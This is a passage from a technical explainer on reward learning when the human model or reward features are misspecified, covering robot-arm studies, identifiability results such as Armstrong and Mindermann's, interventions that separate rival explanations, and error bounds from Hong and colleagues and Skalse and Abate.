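If β falls when the learner combines demonstrations and comparisons, this suggests that the reward model leaves out something the person cares about. In the laptop example, the only feature is distance from the laptop, so a weight of length 1 can only be +1 or −1. Demonstrations alone give −1 and comparisons alone give +1, each with a β of 0.8, so neither type looks suspicious by itself. If both sets are equally informative, the joint estimate of β is about 0. Bobu and colleagues tested demonstrations and physical corrections, but not this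 use.

### How well it works with real people

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a real arm with a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had the same three features in every condition:

| Instruction | In the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. |
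| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Confidence was low for every set of weights. |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations also avoided the laptop and gave high confidence in a reward for doing so. |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | A single demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the correct weights. |

The different starting position raised ρ for some of the paths, so a known feature substituted for the missing one and the method didn't detect that anything was missing. The opposite problem arose with the table. The robot had a feature for height, but its formula didn't match what people meant by staying close to the table. The feature added up the cup's height at every point, so the best trajectory dropped straight to the table and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

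For physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the efficiency of the push:

β = k / (2λ·(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and λ is the penalty on effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to lower it. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly by accident, but a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β is low and the robot learns less from the correction.

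In a user study, 12 new participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's reward model included the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's trajectory significantly closer to the intended one than using a fixed β did (p = 0.001), and the learned weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

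The participants had watched the correct trajectory beforehand and knew exactly what to fix, and the researchers had calibrated the method on labelled corrections from an earlier group. Results might be worse for people with their own, less definite wishes. The robot learned fewer wrong lessons with this method, but it still shouldn't be expected to do the task correctly without the missing feature.

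Bobu and colleagues think perhaps the method's biggest limitation is that it can miss misspecification when the hypothesis space is rich. With many features or a neural network, some wrong reward may explain the input fairly well, and the learner will then treat misspecification as slight noise. The remedy is more data from more varied situations, because a wrong reward that explains one demonstration is unlikely to explain them all. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human model.

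### Where the missing information would matter

A low β doesn't show where the reward model fails. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) addresses this for cases where the person knew something that the data don't record. In the paper's example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard learner infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

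Their method first fits one shared reward to all the recorded trajectories. It then freezes that reward and searches for the smallest separate adjustment to each trajectory's reward that makes the person's actions look near-optimal. Each adjustment applies only to particular regions of the recorded state space, so its location shows where the shared reward fails.

In a simulated navigation task, the demonstrator turned left or right depending on information hidden from the learner. Around the turning point, the standard learner predicted 67.9% of actions correctly, and the adjusted learner predicted 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when the same hidden information determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on separate information. On hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the learner saw only the time, 13.6 after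 Benac and colleagues added measurements with little bearing on treatment, and 5.6 when the learner saw everything recorded.

The size of the adjustment therefore tracks relevant information and largely ignores irrelevant measurements. But it measures missing information only if the demonstrators are experts. A large enough adjustment can make any action look optimal, so the method would also count a clumsy demonstrator's mistakes as hidden knowledge. For the robot arm, where the adjustments occur may be more useful than their size. If they cluster where the cup passes the person, the engineer has a possible missing feature to check with the line test.

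### Teaching the robot a new feature

An engineer who knows that something is missing can use a more flexible reward, such as a neural network that takes in the positions of all the joints and objects. This can explain almost anything, but a few demonstrations will fit many such rewards, which may differ widely in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) instead asks the person to teach the missing feature separately.

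When a correction gives a β below the threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces. In a trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the cup above it and move the cup away until they are comfortable with the distance. The method assumes that the feature declines along the way, so every pair of positions in a trace serves as a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for some pairs being out of order. The robot then adds the new feature to the reward with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the original correction.

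Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Both methods had the features the robot already knew, and the demonstrations were longer than the traces. In three tasks, each with a different missing feature, the feature-trace method learned rewards closer to the true one at every amount of data tested. It also produced better trajectories.

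An expert provided all those data, so the researchers also had 12 people with technical backgrounds teach features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than an expert's, but not significantly (p = 0.0964). The resulting rewards were still more accurate than those the neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), had people teach every feature from scratch before using demonstrations to set the weights. This method also usually outperformed the neural network, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

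In the user study, the researchers told people which feature to teach. Someone who has just corrected a robot probably knows what they were correcting, but a person whose demonstrations conflict with their comparisons may not have noticed the conflict. Even if they know what the reward model leaves out, it may be something hard to demonstrate, like "comfort". The engineer could show them two trajectories that the two learned rewards rank in opposite orders and ask what matters about the difference.

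A new feature, like a new human model, needs checking on held-out desks. If the new features allow every weight to differ between demonstrations and comparisons, they remove any conflict without explaining it.

### Features that demonstrations fail to show

Sometimes the reward model has the right feature, but the demonstrations don't show how much the person cares about it. Someone guiding an arm has to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and watch the laptop, and may lose track of the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this by giving each feature its own β:

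P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁·w₁·Φ₁(ξ) + β₂·w₂·Φ₂(ξ) + …)

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and w for each feature. A weight of 1 on the laptop feature with a β of 0.1 therefore gives the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.1 with a β of 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether the person cares little about the laptop or pays little attention to it.

Inattention can reproduce the original robot arm data exactly. Suppose the careful route loses 1.39 points for delay relative to the quick route and gains 3.59 points for the laptop's safety. If the person ignores the laptop while steering, they count only the delay and take the careful route 20% of the time. When they watch the recordings, they count both, for a total of +2.20, and prefer the careful route 90% of the time. In this case the reward model needs no new feature, but a human model with one β for all features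 is wrong.

The individual weights can help distinguish inattention from a missing feature. Inattention shrinks a feature's weight towards zero, while leaving a feature out of the reward model can reverse the sign of another feature's weight, as it did with −0.8 and +0.8. The engineer can see this difference only if the routes vary delay and distance independently. With just two routes, inattention to the laptop also reverses the overall preference. If no demonstration took place near a laptop, the demonstrations contain no information about the laptop feature's weight, so they can't contradict the comparisons about it.

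### Asking about neglected features

*Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. People who pay attention to a feature tend to keep it at similar values, so a cup height that stays between 8 and 11 cm suggests that the person was paying attention to it, while a laptop distance that ranges from 10 to 60 cm does not. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the method simulates demonstrators who attend to each feature and demonstrators who ignore it, then compares the person's demonstrations with both kinds. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, and the robot then names the features it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that focus on them. When fitting the reward, the method gives the neglected features a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β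 in the new ones.

In simulation, the method recovered the reward faster than requests about random features did, whichever of four features the demonstrator had neglected. The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions. Adding their demonstrations lowered the learned reward's performance by 0.018 when they had no help and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's current behaviour, but raised it by 0.021 when they had first received an explanation that named the neglected feature. On this scale, 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories.

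Explanations did significantly better than the alternatives, but the gain depended on the different β values. Without those values, the explanation condition scored −0.017. When the researchers applied them in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Participants shifted their attention, but the study doesn't clearly show that their demonstrations were better. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect when real people neglect a feature. Workload didn't differ significantly, and participants were as likely to prefer watching the robot as hearing an explanation.

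*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons instead of further demonstrations. The learner keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about well-shown features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparisons that should reduce its uncertainty most, which are mainly about the neglected features. In simulations of two tasks, with either one or two neglected features, this learner beat a standard one by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 configurations.

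Merker and colleagues also tested explanations that told people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, each answering ten questions per task, the new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But the learner was again given the correct list of neglected features. If the list is wrong, the method discards good evidence from the demonstrations and must replace it with answers to questions. Neither 2026 method can help if the feature is missing from the candidate list.

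An engineer who responds to a conflict by discarding the demonstrations' evidence about a feature is in effect deciding that the demonstrations are the faulty source. But a person who gave the laptop little room because they didn't mind the risk would look the same as one who forgot about it. The explanations can also introduce an error, because the learner assumes that people who hear one ignore every other feature. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features.

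If people still weigh delay while the learner assumes they consider only the laptop, delay becomes an omitted feature and the original formula applies. With a laptop weight of 1, a delay weight of −2 and a ρ of 0.9, the learner would again infer a laptop weight of −0.8. The gains in the user study suggest the error wasn't serious there. An engineer can avoid the error by choosing pairs of trajectories that take the same time but differ in distance from the laptop, which makes ρ zero.

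## When several explanations fit, and which further questions separate them

Either a false belief about spills or inattention to the laptop would exactly reproduce the original robot arm data, with careful routes chosen in 20% of demonstrations and 90% of comparisons. Because both explanations predict the same percentages, the engineer can't tell which is right by collecting more responses of the same kind. The problem is worse if the engineer assumes nothing about how people pursue what they want, because any reward function can then explain any behaviour.

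### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all of the person's skills and biases, turns any reward function into a policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so more data would not help. The learner has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs that policy.

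The usual answer to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves as they do.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
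- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these three need only a few lines of code beyond that. A more sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. For example, hearing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details make sensible explanations longer. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

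Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward in the sensible explanation, and having the planner reverse it back before acting, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether someone wants the cup away from the laptop, or wants it close and always does the opposite of what they want.

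Engineers would dismiss the second possibility only because they assume that people mostly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that can't be derived from observations. Choosing a few features for the reward and a Boltzmann-rational human model also involves such assumptions. Despite the theorem, an engineer can still compare a handful of plausible accounts, but the data can't determine which accounts belong on the list.

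### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out someone who does the opposite of what they want in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

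They tested both versions on twelve simulated demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network played the part of the planner. The learner then acted on the reward it had inferred:

| Planner the learner used | Average share of the best possible reward |
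|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal at first, then adjusted to the demonstrations | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one, but using a neural network reduced the reward. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm achieved 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86 to 87% for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also achieved at least 87.5% with every biased demonstrator that chose without noise, but it achieved 8.7% when the demonstrator's only flaw was Boltzmann noise. A precise model can therefore outperform a flexible one when it is slightly wrong, but may be almost useless if it has a serious omission. Shah and colleagues expect better neural planners to reduce the reward lost by using a flexible model.

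Calibrating β also relies on knowing the person's reward in some tasks. Economists use the same idea to learn about beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's reward, beliefs and discounting together. But if the researcher can assume that a serving player wants only to win the game, the player's choices reveal what they believe will happen next.

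Another possible assumption is that people start out suboptimal and improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and proves that some methods can recover the reward in some versions of the problem, and that such guarantees are impossible in others. If someone steering a robot arm improves with practice, their later demonstrations deserve more weight than their first ones.

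### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The explanation that best predicts new behaviour can still be a poor guide to what the demonstrator wanted. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, training the planner and the reward together from scratch produced a model that correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Acting on the inferred reward, however, achieved only 2.6% of the possible reward. When they started from a near-optimal planner, accuracy was lower, at 63.6%, but the share of reward rose to 88.5%. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good in these grids.

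In a 2017 essay on reward learning with a wrong model, Steinhardt and Evans explain how a wrong theory of someone's behavior can predict it better than a nearly correct one. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that identifies the goal but makes small mistakes about the plan could easily score worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. Here, the engineer could offer the person a shortcut to the goal and see whether they take it.

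In another simulation, a person cares about a task but puts it off until the last of nine days. A learner that assumed optimal behaviour plus noise was very confident after six days that the person didn't care. When the person finally did the task, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate. A learner that allowed for an exaggerated preference for the present never became confident that the person didn't care.

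New situations may not settle the question either. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across many such hypothetical situations, but most people would still say that he is addicted and that a helpful assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They base this on what they know about addiction, which a prediction score doesn't include.

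Held-out feedback can still rule out explanations, since a model that predicts it badly is wrong somewhere. Steinhardt and Evans point to the choices people make after reflection, for instance after taking advice or trying the options, as a closer guide to what they value. For the robot arm, the engineer could repeat the comparisons after the person has steered the arm along both routes and seen both results. Turning this idea into a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

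### What a second type of feedback adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to comparisons, even though the person says directly which behaviour is better, because answering is itself behaviour. A policy covers every situation, including the one in which an engineer shows the person two recordings. The blog post *Normative assumptions* makes a similar point about asking people what they value, which is that their answers may be biased or dishonest, and any check on the answers relies on more answers.

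The two-route data show what a second type of feedback can and can't determine. Let d be the true advantage of the careful route, measured in log-odds, and let each type of feedback have its own bias b:

demonstrations: d + b_D = −1.39

comparisons: d + b_C = +2.20

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b_D − b_C = −3.58 (before rounding). The data determine the difference between the two biases, but they leave d open:

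| Assumption about the biases | d | What the person prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons have none | +2.20 | The careful route |
| Demonstrations have none | −1.39 | The quick route |
| The two are equal and opposite | +0.41 | The careful route, slightly |

The conflict does rule out equal biases. If the person had chosen the careful route 90% of the time in both feedback types, the biases would be equal, but they could both be 0 or both 5. If they were both 5, d would be −2.80 and the person would prefer the quick route. Agreement between feedback types is therefore good evidence only if the two types are unlikely to share a bias.

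Economists have worked out what a researcher can learn from two conflicting sets of choices under explicit assumptions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that change with an arbitrary detail, which they call a frame. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. They make these assumptions:

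- A person's preference doesn't depend on the frame.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.
- Which customers see which frame is effectively random.

Under these assumptions, 40% of customers share their data despite the opt-in default and 35% refuse despite the opt-out default. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 53% of this group prefer to share. The remaining 25% follow the default, so their preferences are unknown, and the proportion of all customers who prefer to share is between 40% and 65%. Goldin and Reck point out that the second assumption fails if people make the same mistake in every frame.

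In reward learning, the first assumption, that a frame doesn't change what the person wants, may be the hardest to defend. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it isn't a frame. If someone squeezes into small gaps as a driver but prefers wide ones as a passenger, an engineer doesn't know whether being in control is a frame, like a default setting, or changes what the person wants, as the season does.

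*Normative assumptions* illustrates the same difficulty with three versions of one experiment. People offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and nearly everyone calls this a bias. They would probably also offer more after a compliment from the seller, which seems somewhat more reasonable. If the exchange will be broadcast, the post calls the higher offer perfectly rational. The behaviour is similar in each version, but the verdict depends on which details the observer considers relevant. Similarly, an engineer who considers the −3.58 a bias will keep it out of the reward, and one who considers it a missing feature will put it in.

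### Two accounts of the same twenty responses

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. The call fits both explanations. A hand in which she already knew Bob's cards could separate them, though interpreting what she did would still require assumptions about her. An engineer can do the same with the robot arm by finding a situation in which two plausible explanations lead to different predictions.

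According to the slip account, the person prefers the careful route and sets out on it 90% of the time, as the comparisons suggest. But the arm drifts towards the shorter, quicker route, so the person slips onto it in 78% of these attempts. As a result, 0.9 × 0.22, or about 20%, of the demonstrations are careful. Unlike Boltzmann noise, these slips can make the preferred route appear in fewer than half of the demonstrations, because they go in only one direction.

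In the missing-feature account, the person makes no slips. They stand beside the arm when demonstrating, and the careful route brings hot coffee towards them. When they compare recordings on a screen, there is no coffee nearby. Their dislike of the coffee lowers the log-odds of choosing the careful route in a demonstration by 3.58, from +2.20 to −1.39, which also gives 20%.

Both accounts have a log-likelihood of −8.25, the same as the separate fits. But the robot should take the careful route if the slip account is right, and avoid that route when someone is standing there if the missing-feature account is right.

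Repeating the demonstrations wouldn't separate the two accounts, because both give the careful route a 20% chance on each attempt and so predict that 32% of repeated pairs will differ. The engineer could separate them with a slip-free interface: two buttons, each of which reliably sends the arm along one route, with the person standing in the same place and the coffee just as hot. The slip account then predicts 90% careful routes, because nothing interferes with the person's choice, while the missing-feature account still predicts 20%.

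Each careful choice multiplies the odds in favour of the slip account by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each quick choice divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After five choices, the evidence is as follows:

| Careful choices out of 5 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 1,800 to 1 for slips |
| 4 | 51 to 1 for slips |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 for slips |
| 2 | 25 to 1 for the missing feature |
| 1 | About 900 to 1 for the missing feature |
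| 0 | Over 30,000 to 1 for the missing feature |

The result would be inconclusive only if exactly three of the five choices were careful, which has a probability of between 5% and 7% under either explanation. Five button presses would therefore usually separate two explanations that ordinary demonstrations and comparisons could not, however many were collected.

The 90% and the 20% each come from only ten responses, and allowing for that uncertainty lowers the odds. If every percentage was equally likely before those responses, four careful choices out of five favour slips by about 11 to 1 instead of 51 to 1. The engineer also has to multiply these odds by how much more or less plausible slips were than the other account to begin with.

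Odds can also favour one bad explanation over another. Suppose the person chooses the careful route in 11 of 20 button presses. This result favours the missing feature by about 9 to 1, but under either explanation, the chance of a result at least this far from the prediction is below 1 in 1,000. Both explanations are probably wrong, so the engineer should look for a third.

Switching to buttons may change more than the number of slips. If the buttons are across the room, the hot coffee no longer comes near the person, so the missing-feature account also predicts 90%. Even if the buttons are beside the arm, pressing one takes less concentration than steering, so someone who had been neglecting the laptop might now remember it. A false belief about spills would remain. Four careful choices out of five therefore suggest that something about steering is the cause, though not necessarily slips.

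### Five interventions and what they predict

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of interventions. It models a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. If the person sometimes mistakes a failure for a success, their choices look exactly like those of an unbiased person whose options succeed more often. For example, if an option works half the time and the person mistakes one failure in five for a success, they act as though it works 60% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which kind of person they are watching, however long they watch.

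Biechy and colleagues then let the observer force an option to fail repeatedly. An unbiased person stops choosing it, while someone who discounts evidence against their existing beliefs continues. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two. But an intervention can separate explanations only if they predict different responses to it. Forced failures therefore can't distinguish an unbiased person from someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures, because both respond to failures in the same way.

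Sixteen failures in a row would also frustrate real users, and Biechy and colleagues say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. An engineer can use gentler interventions that don't involve deception:

| Intervention | Noise | Wrong human model | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Answers often change | A fixed bias mostly produces the same answer | Answers mostly stay the same |
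| Make control easier | The preferred route leads by more | Demonstrations move towards comparisons if the error was in steering | Little changes while the feature is still present |
| Name a feature | Little changes | Demonstrations change if the person had overlooked it | Comparisons move towards demonstrations if the person now allows for it |
| Change the environment | The same preference appears everywhere | The conflict grows or shrinks with the difficulty of steering or with the false belief | The conflict disappears where both routes have the same amount of the feature |
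| Set a known goal | The person usually chooses the better option | The person keeps missing the goal in the same way | The person reaches the goal if they can set their own wishes aside |

These predictions are tendencies, because each explanation covers several possible causes. Before collecting data, the engineer should write down what each specific account predicts, then start with the intervention where those predictions differ most.

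When repeating a question, the engineer should keep it identical. Ghafouri and colleagues compared individual raters' scores on pairs of similar prompts. In one widely used dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these pairs, and in another on about a third. Some of this is probably inconsistency, but some may reflect real preferences, because the prompts were similar and not identical.

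Naming a feature can remind an inattentive demonstrator of it, and can also test whether a feature is missing. In the hot coffee example, the engineer would ask the person to compare the recordings while imagining that they are standing beside the arm. If the missing-feature account is right, their preference should shift towards the quick route. People may not imagine the discomfort accurately, so it would be better to have them stand beside the arm and watch both routes before answering.

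Changing the environment works only if the new layout separates features that previously varied together. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous when a second environment would resolve the ambiguity. In their simulations, demonstrations from an average of four to six well-chosen layouts led to almost no loss of reward in unseen layouts, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen layouts did worse. Their method assumes a perfect teacher, so it selects layouts for what they reveal about the reward. An engineer who doubts the human model also needs layouts that vary the difficulty of steering without changing what is at stake.

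Setting a known goal can reject the slip account without buttons. If the person slips in 78% of attempts, they can take the careful route at most about 22% of the time, even if they always intend to. In the calibration example, the person took it 7 times out of 10 after hearing that it scored more. With a 78% slip rate, the probability of seven or more is about 0.002. If the person had taken it only twice, the result would fit the slip account, but also someone who refuses to bring hot coffee towards themselves for points.

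Two interventions together can point to an explanation that wasn't on the original list. Suppose the person chooses the careful route in four of five button presses, and steers along it 7 times out of 10 when told that it scores more. The button presses count against the missing feature, and the steering results count against frequent slips. Inattention would explain both results, because the person would be able to steer the careful route but would forget about the laptop while concentrating on steering. The engineer can test this by reminding the person about the laptop before some ordinary demonstrations, without mentioning points. If inattention is the cause, the share of careful routes should rise well above 20%.

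## How far a wrong human model can distort the inferred reward

Finding the cause of a conflict can take several rounds of experiments, and the robot may have to act on a fitted reward in the meantime. The engineer therefore needs to know how wrong that reward could be if the human model is wrong.

### What the learner converges to

As data accumulate, maximum likelihood converges to the reward whose predictions come closest to the person's real behaviour, even if no reward predicts that behaviour well. The econometrician Halbert White set out conditions for this in 1982. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

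KL(person ‖ model) = Σ p·ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible responses, p is how often the person gives each one, and q is the probability that the model assigns to it. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right and grows as its predictions get worse. In 2012, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner's posterior also narrows around the reward that minimizes this divergence. More data of the same kind therefore make the learner more confident without bringing it closer to the true reward. They also showed that the posterior's width can misstate the uncertainty even about the reward it narrows around.

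In a joint fit, the closest reward also depends on how many responses of each type the engineer collected. For the robot arm, the careful-route rate is 0.2 in demonstrations and 0.9 in comparisons, and a joint fit with one β predicts the overall average. With ten responses of each type, the average is 0.55, so the robot takes the careful route. With thirty demonstrations and ten comparisons, the average is 0.375, so the robot takes the quick route, even though the person hasn't changed. The robot switches to the quick route once there are more than four demonstrations for every three comparisons.

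The learner can become almost certain that the person prefers the careful route or that they prefer the quick one, depending on the mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose it has two candidate rewards, one predicting that the person chooses the careful route 55% of the time and the other 45%. After 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the odds are 55 to 1 that the person prefers the careful route. After 150 demonstrations and 50 comparisons, they are about 23,000 to 1 that the person prefers the quick one.

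Fitting a separate β for each type doesn't remove the problem, because the learner still has to treat one type as coin flips. Doing so lowers the log-likelihood by 0.19 per demonstration or 0.37 per comparison, so the learner ignores the type with the smaller total reduction. With ten of each, it ignores the demonstrations, but with thirty demonstrations and ten comparisons, it ignores the comparisons and chooses the quick route.

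The mix of situations in the data affects the inferred reward in the same way. In the example where the reward model omitted the cup's distance from the person's body, the fitted laptop weight would depend on how many desks had the laptop opposite the person. If the human model and the features were right, changing the mix would change only the precision of the estimate. An engineer can therefore refit the reward on a different mix of situations, and a change in the fitted weights larger than chance would explain is another sign of misspecification.

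### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

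Their first theorem covers any assumed model, any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any divergence, however small. They construct a person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. This person wants low numbers but vastly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person would rarely pick a number in it, which keeps the divergence small. If the learner's only observation is a 1, it infers that the person wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset. A second batch of demonstrations would probably expose it. The example also can't work with just two routes, because a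 small divergence then means that the real and predicted percentages are close.

The second theorem gives an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

Here θ\* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The average on the right is over the states the person actually visits, and the model's predictions are computed from the true reward. The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means the log-probability of any response, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. When c is large, the data make it easy to tell rewards apart.

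This limit follows from how well the inferred and true rewards fit the data under the wrong model. The inferred reward fits better, but its advantage can't exceed the KL divergence, because no prediction can fit better than the person's real probabilities. Strong log-concavity implies that rewards far from the best-fitting one fit much worse, so the true reward can't be far from the inferred one.

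Suppose the careful route is better by 2.20 in log-odds, so the model predicts that the person takes it 90% of the time, and the learner considers only values between −2.20 and +2.20. Then c is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the person takes the careful route in 80% of demonstrations, the divergence is 0.044 and the limit on the error is 0.99, close to the actual error of 0.81. If the person takes it in only 20%, the divergence is 1.36 and the limit is 5.5, which is wider than the range of values and so rules nothing out. The formula guarantees that the learner correctly infers that the careful route is better if the person takes it at least 66% of the time, although anything above half would be enough.

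Hong and colleagues also prove that short-sightedness and false beliefs about the dynamics each cause a divergence at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. For false beliefs, the constant is 2·|A|·R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount rate. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the constant is 75,000. A belief error of 0.01 then allows a divergence of up to 750, which is too large to be a useful limit.

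Strong log-concavity can also fail for sensible behaviour. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A person who goes up could therefore have either of two quite different rewards.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the constants. In three small grids, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It had to avoid lava, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. As each bias grew stronger, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the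 divergence.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or were still learning to play.

In a test with human data, ten people played the game and often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they failed to allow for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the demonstrator. They then gradually changed the learner's human model from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The closer the model came to that policy, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

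In each experiment, the learner inferred only one number. The human-data test also improved the model by moving it straight towards the demonstrator's behaviour. An engineer who corrects one bias at a time may not get the same improvement, because biases can cancel. If a false belief adds 1 to the log-odds of the careful route and inattention subtracts 1, adding only the false belief to the human model makes it more realistic in one respect but makes the reward estimate worse, because the model's predictions move away from what the person does.

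### Which errors preserve the ranking

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from what the engineer needs the inferred reward to get right. They study learning from demonstrations when the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. Let f be the assumed human model, g the person's real way of choosing and R\* the true reward. The learner looks for a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*), meaning that the assumed model reproduces the observed behaviour. For f to be robust to g, every such R must be equivalent to R\* in the respects the engineer needs. The model f must also be able to reproduce any behaviour that g produces, and it must recover an equivalent reward when it is correct.

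The answer depends on what "equivalent" means. For the Boltzmann-rational model, they prove the following:

| What the inferred reward must preserve | Errors in the human model that do no harm |
|---|---|
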